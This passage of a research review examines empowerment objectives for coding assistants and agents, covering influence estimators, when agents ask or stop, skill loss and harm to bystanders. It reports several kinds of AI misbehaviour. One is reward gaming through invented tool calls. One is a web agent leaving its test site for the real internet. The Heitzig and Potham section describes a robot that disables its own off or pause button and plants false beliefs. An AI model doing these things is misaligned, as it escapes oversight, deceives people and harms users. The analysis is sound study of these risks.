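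In code completion, the user's action is the next piece of text, and stored programs contain many examples. People who use agents type much less. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each user message. The programmer never typed the commands that the agent ran, so asking which ones the programmer "would predictably have taken" means asking what someone doing the job by hand would do. Recordings of developers at work could provide examples. Transcripts of agents are easier to collect, but an estimator trained on them would learn what agents predictably do, so the agent would end up imitating itself.

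Developers could instead count only what users do in these sessions, such as approving or correcting a step. If a programmer approves 99 per cent of requests to run a command, each approval decision has only 0.08 bits of entropy, and under a rule based on predictability, the agent would stop asking. That makes sense for commands that run tests, but much less sense for commands that delete orders, where the purpose of asking is to catch the rare refusal.

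The state is also harder to define for an agent. For a completion assistant it is the text of the program, but an agent can change files, databases and running services, and send messages. If all of this counts, even influence over the timestamps in a log file adds to the user's empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, met this problem when they trained agents to increase their own empowerment in a survival game and in robotics simulations. They point out that an agent can score well by disturbing meaningless variables that it controls. In the game, they therefore counted only influence over the agent's inventory. Had they included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to lower its own health.

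With that restriction, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, without any reward for doing so. This is impressive evidence that empowerment can produce sensible behaviour in a complicated world. But somebody had to choose the variables, which for a programmer's agent would mean deciding in advance which parts of the result the user cares about. One of the attractions of empowerment was that it avoided that sort of judgement.

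The remaining choice is the horizon, or how far ahead to look for the effects of the user's actions. Empower looks only one step ahead and sets a fixed limit on the total uncertainty of the whole continuation. If a developer applied the same limit to an agent's actions, they would need an average probability of about 0.97 for the agent to get through a hundred of them, even at the looser threshold, so the agent would stop partly because the task was long. Giving each action its own limit would solve this, but then a series of individually likely steps could take the agent far from what the user wanted.

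Measuring empowerment over a short horizon also misses lasting damage. Looking only one step ahead does limited harm in a text editor, because the programmer can delete a bad line a minute later. But if an agent runs a clean-up script that deletes the only copy of the data, the programmer loses later choices that a one-step measure doesn't count.

As of early December 2026, no paper appears to have described a whole-task agent trained to increase its user's empowerment. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a related method, which rewards an agent at each turn for the information its action draws out of the user or the environment. On average, this reward is the mutual information between the feedback the agent receives and the action it takes next. When the feedback comes from the user, the reward measures the user's influence over the agent's next step, which is close to empowerment. However, the reward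 treats a tool's error message the same way as a user's answer, and influence over the agent's next step may have no effect on the finished work.

### Estimating an agent's influence from transcripts

An empowerment reward for agents would need a way to measure influence in long text interactions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) provides one, called EELMA, but it measures the agent's own influence. The actions in the formula are the agent's clicks, moves and tool calls, and the user doesn't appear in it. Song and colleagues designed EELMA to evaluate agents without having to write tasks and grade the answers. They hoped that an agent with more influence over its surroundings would also be more capable.

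EELMA estimates effective empowerment, the influence of the actions an agent actually tends to take. It first splits transcripts into sets of three texts: what the agent observed ($o$), what it did ($a$), and what it observed a random number of steps later ($o^+$). A pretrained language model then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. EELMA uses embeddings because counting how often each observation follows each action doesn't work well when texts such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words.

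Two contrastive scores, learned much as in ESR, then measure how well a situation matches a later observation. One uses the earlier observation and the action together, and the other uses the earlier observation alone. The estimate is their average difference:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o, a)^\top \psi(o^+) - \phi(o)^\top \psi(o^+)\big].$$

Suppose an agent on a shop's website can click "Orders" or "Customers". If the links open different pages, knowing which one the agent clicked makes it easier to pick out what it saw next, and the difference is positive. If both open the same login page, knowing which one it clicked doesn't help, and the difference should be zero.

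In practice it may not be exactly zero, because EELMA lacks the two-way matching that ESR uses to keep situation-dependent terms out of the scores. Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

Song and colleagues checked the estimates in small gridworlds and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, where they could calculate the exact values. The rank correlation between estimated and exact values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order. When a language model rephrased the gridworld observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting. These results show that the method works in small worlds with a few dozen states.

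Websites are a harder test, and nobody can calculate the exact values for them, so Song and colleagues checked whether agents with more estimated influence did better at their tasks. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites modeled on real ones. Agents scored higher if they succeeded in fewer steps.

| Part of WebArena | Link between influence and success |
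|---|---|
| GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Shopping | No clear relationship |
| All parts pooled | Rank correlation of 0.39 |

Each high correlation is based on only a handful of agents, so adding a few more could easily change it. The pooled correlation is modest, although simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, did worse, at between −0.04 and 0.16. In the Shopping tasks, agents had plenty of influence but seemed to fail because they had to reason about prices after reaching the right pages. On the Reddit site, one model scored high on influence because it left the test copy in 40 per cent of its runs and browsed the real internet.

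The worst failure came in τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools for tasks such as looking up orders. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. In the airline tasks, EELMA's estimates rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74, and so did performance. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the estimates fell with size. The smaller models made up a variety of invalid tool calls, and each one produced a different error message. EELMA counted this as influence because the calls determined what the agent saw next.

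### Influence as a reward

Song and colleagues recommend EELMA as a supplement to success rates, and an occasional failure like this is tolerable for that purpose. Such failures are a bigger problem in training, because reinforcement learning makes whatever raises the score more common. Inventing tool calls is easier than doing the job, so an agent rewarded for EELMA's estimate might well learn to invent them. It would also learn to increase its own influence, which is the power-seeking that Ellis and colleagues warn about.

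Measuring the user's influence would avoid the power-seeking, but the agent could still raise the score in trivial ways. Suppose it can give the clean-up tool either a switch between two rules for duplicates or a choice of 256 background colours. The switch gives the programmer at most 1 bit of influence, while the colours give up to 8. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that this can happen on any scale, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer an interface with great influence over irrelevant details to one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have.

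Information scores can also be high when the person doesn't get what they asked for. If the agent applies the customer rule whenever the programmer asks for the order-number rule, and vice versa, the request still completely determines the result. The same paper proves that swapping outcomes like this leaves the mutual information between goals and results unchanged, even when nobody gets what they want. In its simulations of random environments, scores for influence and for achieving goals were correlated, but the same state ranked best on both only about half the time.

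Empower can't be gamed this way, because the assistant learns by imitation and is never rewarded for a high score. An agent trained the same way on recordings of developers would likewise have no incentive to invent tool calls, unless the developers had done so.

EELMA may be more useful for finding moments when an agent should check with someone. In another experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the Shopping Admin site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, although the estimator received no information that logging in was important.

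It seems reasonable to pause an agent that has just gained control of a database, even if the step was predictable. But watching for gains in control would miss the agent's choice of rule for duplicates, because that choice could affect the programmer's orders but not the agent's powers.

### Asking and stopping

When a completion assistant stops, the programmer can see the cursor and carry on typing. An agent that stops in the middle of a job has to explain what it needs, so in practice stopping usually means asking a question. Ellis and colleagues object that questions interrupt people, which is a good objection when someone is typing but a weaker one when they have handed over a task and gone to do something else. The main drawback then is delay, since an agent that asks a question while the programmer is at lunch may sit idle until they get back.

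Asking before starting work avoids much of that delay. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested this approach on 100 programming tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each original job had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by a language model that knew the full requirements. It then had to build the software without further help. These are the shares of tasks that passed every test:

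| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 per cent after asking questions. These gains are large, but they probably overstate how much asking helps in ordinary work. The tests required particular inputs and outputs, and an agent that couldn't ask about them could build a reasonable program and still fail. The simulated client was also always available, and a supervising agent checked its answers for accuracy and completeness.

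An agent can ask about a requirement and still get it wrong. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agent on requirements that the client had fully explained, it answered incorrectly on between 3 and 6 per cent of them, depending on the model. The real conversations behind the tasks offer some support for asking early. In conversations where clients revealed requirements after the initial request, about 69 per cent of these appeared in the first quarter, on average. The rest came later, so a single round of questions at the start won't always be enough.

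The choice of questions also matters. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information from bug reports, an agent's success rate at fixing the bugs fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Details of the error, such as the error message, seemed to help most, although the ranking was uncertain. Some questions were useless because no ordinary user could answer them. Users can often say which web address appears in an error message, for example, but not what state the cache manager was in.

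They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant questions that users could answer. In tests with a simulated user, the agent fixed about 37 per cent of bugs whether CLARITI or GPT-5 asked the questions, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per bug on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. This suggests that an agent can learn to ask fewer questions without fixing fewer bugs.

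In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for completing the task, asking questions that took the user little effort to answer, and following the user's preferences about how to interact. On software and web research tasks, the trained agents scored 16.7 points higher on average than strong models including GPT-5. The feedback came from simulated users, so the gain may not be as large with people. Still, feedback training has been tested on agents that carry out whole tasks, whereas empowerment training has only been suggested for them.

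The questions in these studies are not always about decisions. A missing error message is a fact that the user happens to have. The same mixture appears in real use. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified the reasons why Claude Code stopped work, and the most common were:

- offering the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent)
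- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent)
- asking for passwords or other access (12 per cent)
- getting approval before an action (11 per cent).

Only the choice between approaches is clearly a decision point in Ellis and colleagues' sense, though a vague request can hide one. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic, which trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The frequency of questions can't show whether the agent stops at the right moments, so someone would need to check what it decided without asking.

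### Do assistants leave important decisions to people?

An agent could also decide when to stop based on how important a decision is, even when the user's choice is easy to predict. Someone in a miserable job may be very likely to quit, but most people would still want to make that choice themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chat assistants leave such choices to the user. In each test, a simulated user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. Another model scores the assistant's response, starting from 10 and deducting points for behaviour that takes the decision away from the user.

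Across 25 models and 500 such tests, the average score for deferring important decisions was 39.2 per cent. A typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. The average was 59.5 per cent for Anthropic's models, 42.5 for Google's, 30.3 for Meta's, 26.1 for OpenAI's and 17.8 for xAI's. Scores could differ just as much within a company, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8 per cent and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5.

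The benchmark also tested whether assistants ask for crucial missing information. The average score was 24.2 per cent, but the newest models at the time scored between 62 and 81 per cent, while twelve older ones scored below 10 per cent. Scores for deferring decisions did not improve as clearly, so better models may learn to ask about what they don't know without learning to leave a choice to the user.

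These results are only indirectly relevant to coding agents. The tests are single messages about jobs and relationships, the models are from 2025 or earlier, and no assistant carried out a task. The scoring is also open to dispute. The 468 people who rated some of the same answers agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scoring model's ratings agreed better with their average, at 0.58.

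A deeper problem with deducting points here is that the user has explicitly asked the assistant to decide. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on today's assistants for such choices after a single message. That seems right for quitting a job, but a programmer who asks an agent to pick between two libraries that read spreadsheets would have good reason to be annoyed if it declined. *HumanAgencyBench* doesn't help to distinguish these two kinds of choice, and Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't train models to maximize its scores.

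### When people hand over more

Studies with programmers suggest that handing over more work saves a lot of time. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, compared two modes of GitHub Copilot in a study of 24 developers who were getting to know existing code. Copilot Ask is an assistant inside the editor, while Copilot Agent carries out tasks itself. With the agent, developers took 61.7 per cent less time on average and scored 57.4 per cent lower on a standard workload questionnaire, but the correctness of the code did not improve significantly.

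The lack of a significant improvement doesn't show that the code was equally good, since a study of this size could miss a moderate difference in either direction. But if correctness was roughly the same, most developers would accept the saving. Appelt and Glauben also found that people moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, a shift they worried could lead to over-reliance and loss of skill. Passive supervision has a more immediate consequence for where an agent should stop, because the user may not be watching closely enough to notice the agent's wrong assumptions.

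In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) studied help that arrives without a request. Their 18 participants programmed with three versions of an assistant. One responded only to prompts. Another also offered help without being asked, timed to fall between parts of a task, and could edit the code directly. The full version, Codellaborator, added a cursor that showed the assistant's position and activity, and let the user discuss a piece of code right beside that code.

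Unrequested help made people more efficient, but it also disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the assistant was doing. The visible cursor and local discussions reduced both problems. Some participants were glad to concentrate on the overall design, while others felt they no longer understood their own code and worried about maintaining it. The study is small and its models are now old, but visibility probably still helps. A user who can see which rule the agent is using can object without the agent having to stop and ask.

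Experienced users of Claude Code seem to replace approval in advance with occasional corrections. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. In about a third of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which suggests that it often failed to stop by itself when it should have.

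### The case for full delegation

These findings also support the more radical view that an agent should finish the job and let the user judge the result. Someone who hires a builder wants to choose the kitchen without supervising every cut. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in Claude Code. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

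The agent took about 12 actions per message from users who were expert in the task, and about 5 per message from novices. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28 to 33 per cent of the time, roughly twice the rate for novices. Users can therefore delegate execution without giving up control. Experts may be better at saying what they want, which leaves the agent with less to ask.

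A finished result can also be easier to judge than a question. A programmer has to think about whether two orders by the same customer on the same day should count as duplicates, but a list of the 40 orders that the agent proposes to delete may make the answer obvious. If the agent can build a version in a few minutes, it could build one for each possible rule and let the programmer compare them. An assistant that stopped at the decision point would have saved little computing time and left the programmer with more of the work. This argument gets stronger as agents become faster and more reliable.

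Mistakes are usually reversible, too. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic judged that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Within the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, but the trend is consistent with frequent check-ins becoming less necessary.

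Claude also sorted the decisions into planning and execution from transcripts, and it could easily have misclassified choices that no one discussed. If the agent writes `order.number` in the middle of a script, this may look like an execution detail, although it determines which customers lose an order. Such a choice would count towards the 80 per cent that users leave to the agent, whether or not they knew about it. The *SWE-Clar* results show how badly delegation can go when the agent lacks information that only the user has.

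Full delegation therefore works best when the agent has the requirements, can undo its actions, and reports its choices in a form the user will read. For the duplicate orders, it could do everything up to the deletion, show the programmer the rule and the list, and wait. This is worth waiting for however predictable the programmer's answer is, because a wrong guess is hard to fix after the deletion but wastes only a few minutes of the agent's time before it.

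## Does more influence for the user serve the user and other people?

An assistant could stop in the right places and still serve its user badly if the user needs something other than influence. Influence is a proxy for what people want, and they often want things that reduce their influence. Increasing one person's influence can also reduce someone else's.

### Choices that close off other choices

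Myers and colleagues write in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment is that it can conflict with what a person wants. For example, a family that chooses to have a child then has far fewer options for where to travel on vacation. Myers and colleagues don't want assistants to stand in the way of such families, but an assistant that only maximized empowerment could have a reason to.

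A programmer faces a smaller version of this choice when picking a database for the orders. Code that relies on one database's special features can be short and fast, but it is hard to move to another. An extra layer of code that works with any of four databases keeps 2 bits of choice open, but somebody has to maintain it for years. A programmer who is happy with one database would be right to commit to it. An agent that maximized classical empowerment would tend to write the extra layer even for that programmer.

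Effective empowerment reduces the problem because it counts only what people tend to do. If programmers in this position almost never change databases, the option to change adds almost nothing to the programmer's effective empowerment, so the assistant's objective barely falls when it helps the programmer commit to one database.

This doesn't help when people use the options they would be giving up. Suppose the family chooses among eight equally likely vacation destinations each year, but would choose between only two if it had a small child. Its influence over vacations would fall from 3 bits a year to 1. The choice to have a child also carries influence, but a single yes-or-no choice adds at most 1 bit, and it adds none if the family has already decided, because the choice is then predictable. An assistant that counted only vacations and this choice would score higher by preventing the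 family from having the child. A real family would also gain influence, for instance over how the child grows up, so its total influence could rise or fall. But the total would depend on which consequences the developer had included, and hardly at all on how much the family wanted a child. The theorem linking influence to reward doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only an average over many possible goals.

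Empower avoids the conflict because it never rewards an assistant for keeping options open. Once the programmer imports a particular database library, the lines that connect to it become predictable, so the assistant writes them and furthers the commitment to that library. The conflict matters more for a future agent that learns by reinforcement to increase the user's influence over a long project. Feedback has an advantage in that case because the programmer can reject the extra layer, and that rejection affects what the agent learns.

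### Do users keep their skills?

Leaving decisions to users does little good if they lose the ability to decide well. Ellis and colleagues argue that an assistant that writes the boilerplate lets people concentrate on important design decisions. That is plausible for an experienced programmer, but a beginner may learn from writing the boilerplate.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least once a week for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a ten-minute warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant in a sidebar, which had access to their code and would write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told participants about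 the quiz but encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, according to a summary by Anthropic. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that fixing those errors taught them to debug.

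The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
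| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

By these figures, the twelve people who relied on the assistant for code or debugging averaged about 33 per cent. The twelve who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. However, participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more capable or curious to begin with.

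The groups are also tiny, and the newsletter Engineer's Codex points out that the highest-scoring group had two people. It also objects that the quiz left out writing code, which is what AI helps with most, and that it measured what people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial. Anthropic accepts that a quiz taken immediately afterwards may not predict long-term skill.

Other studies suggest that AI harms learning mainly when it does the practice for the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48 per cent. In a later exam without the tutor, students who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them,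 and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

The evidence from people who choose whether to use AI is harder to interpret. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, the contest site that supplied the problems for Empower's training. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite programming contests. According to the paper, this is consistent with some people using AI to replace practice and others using it to supplement it.

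Empower has the assistant write the routine lines. A user who is new to Trio might need a line that opens a "nursery", the block in which Trio runs several tasks together. A language model trained on plenty of Trio code could easily predict that line, so the assistant would supply it, even though the user couldn't have written it. The estimator predicts what a competent author would type, regardless of what the user knows, so it can't distinguish a line the user is tired of writing from one the user has never written.

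Nobody seems to have tested whether Empower affects learning, but there is reason to expect less harm than in the trial, because its suggestions are short and the user can't ask it for a whole solution. Anthropic expects remembering syntax to matter less in future than designing systems, which would also favour Empower's division of labour. But users still have to recognize when a line they accepted is wrong, and the AI group in the trial did worst at debugging. Agents probably pose a greater risk, since their users tend to end up supervising passively.

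An empowerment objective with a long enough horizon could reward teaching, because a more skilled user has more influence later. Empower looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't reward teaching. Training on accepted suggestions has the same gap, because a programmer's reaction to a suggestion doesn't measure what the programmer failed to learn.

### Harm to bystanders

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies assistants that serve one person in a space they share with others. It measures the harm to a bystander by comparing two assistants:

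$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The bystander may still end up in the same places, but their own actions have less influence on where they end up.

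The paper tests this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. One version of the assistant learns to increase the user's empowerment, and another learns to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither takes the bystander's interests into account. These are the shares of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 random layouts for each level of ability:

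| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For assistants that could move only neighbouring boxes, the two objectives did not differ significantly. For the more capable assistants, empowerment maximization was much less harmful, but it still caused harm in over a quarter of the layouts. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there.

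The goal-inference assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. The paper suggests that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's influence, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. If that explanation is right, the 27 per cent rate is partly due to this modelling choice, and another way of estimating empowerment might give a higher rate.

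The paper also proves that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses actions that help the user but hurt the bystander more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting total loss exceeds anything the bystander gains elsewhere. A crowded grid provides opportunities for such actions, but the assistant's objective affects how often it takes them.

The rates would probably be different in a software team, because people get in each other's way far more on a 25-cell grid than in a large code base. The paper's definition of harm includes any fall in empowerment, however small, so the rates measure how often harm occurred but not how serious it was. Goal inference also differs from training on ratings or accepted suggestions, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence about coding assistants trained on feedback.

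The mechanism could still appear in shared code. The paper's example is a coding assistant that suggests infrastructure changes that break other developers' workflows. In the duplicate-orders case, a billing team might use the same clean-up function and choose its rule in a shared settings file. An agent working for the programmer could move the rule into the programmer's own module. The billing team could still edit the settings file, but its edits would no longer have any effect. A test suite might miss this because the function still works. Unlike the bystander in the grid, the billing team can object in code review or restore an earlier version if someone notices the change.

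Empower's completions carry less of this risk than an agent's changes, because the billing team is no worse off when the assistant types a line the programmer would have typed anyway. Feedback training doesn't protect the billing team either, since the programmer is the one who accepts or rejects the change.

As a remedy, the paper tested training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where training for the user alone had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user earned significantly fewer points. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, and somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets.

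Myers and colleagues warn developers to consider past inequalities of power when deciding whom to empower. They also note that reversing a sign in the objective would produce an agent that minimizes a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

### Dividing power among people and over time

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a formula for these weights. They start with the probability $V_h(g)$ that person $h$ attains goal $g$, given how the assistant, which they call the robot, behaves. With the settings from their experiment, the person's power $W_h$ in bits is

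$$W_h = \log_2 X_h, \qquad X_h = \sum_g V_h(g)^2.$$

Squaring the probabilities gives reliable outcomes more weight. Someone who can get either of two results for certain has $X_h = 2$, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in total, can get any one result with probability 1/2. This gives $X_h = 4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, or 0 bits.

The robot's reward at each moment combines everyone's power:

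$$U = -\left(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}\right)^{1.1}.$$

If the billing team counts as one person, and it and the programmer have 1 bit each, the sum in brackets is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away the billing team's last choice, the team's term alone rises to 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much the programmer gains. The robot therefore has no reason to make that trade. Simply adding up everyone's bits would allow the trade whenever the programmer gained more than 1 bit.

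The robot then adds up $U$ over the future, with a small discount for later moments. The exponent of 1.1 makes it prefer a steady level of power. Suppose one person has 1 bit and another has 2, and they swap in the next period. The sum is then 0.75 in both periods. If both people instead have 1 bit now and 2 bits later, the sums are 1 and 0.5. Both sequences total 1.5 without the exponent, but with it the steady sequence has the smaller penalty. Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive similar formulas from a list of axioms and add a separate setting for how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty.

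Their approach may reduce the conflict between options and goals to some extra questions, but it doesn't remove it. The robot will eventually carry out an irreversible command, because otherwise the person could never attain that goal, but it may ask for confirmation first. In an example from the 2026 paper, a person picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time and discounts a result by 1 per cent for each step of delay. Asking for one confirmation raises the discounted chance of the right result from about 0.89 to 0.96, while asking for a second lowers it slightly. This assumes that the robot's objective includes only the person's present power. According to the 2025 paper, a robot whose objective also included later power would ask more often, since delay keeps the decision open.

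Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise between pure empowerment and assistance games. The robot could start by giving every possible goal equal weight, then shift the weights as it learns what the person wants. The faster it learned, the more it would act like an ordinary assistant.

The paper acknowledges that the robot would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and that it might even disable a pause button if it considered itself useful enough. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead to worse outcomes. Getting the robot to make people less dependent on it would require an additional assumption, such as a small chance that it will start acting at random.

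They reply that the robot would do these things only if they increased human power overall, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This is not very reassuring, because the robot would judge the increase using its own model of the world. They acknowledge this danger, warning that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. They also call for independent attempts to break the approach, and they deliberately design the robot not to maximize fully.

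The 2025 paper tested the approach only in a gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but a test with one person can't show whether the rule for dividing power among people works. The 2026 paper leaves larger-scale methods and tests with real people to future work.

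As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a language model on this measure of power. The closest work concerns the world model needed for the calculation, which describes the people involved, their possible actions and the consequences. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), including Heitzig, asked five language models to write such world models from plain-language descriptions. For nine simple games, 134 of 135 world models passed a strict check for whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference version.

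A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because a situation can have several reasonable models. The most common difference was structure that the reference didn't contain. In a power calculation, an invented action could make someone seem to have options they don't have. Djaffal and colleagues also warn that a world model can run correctly and still leave out a relevant participant. If the model of the shared code left out the billing team, even a formula that protects everyone's last choice wouldn't protect that team.
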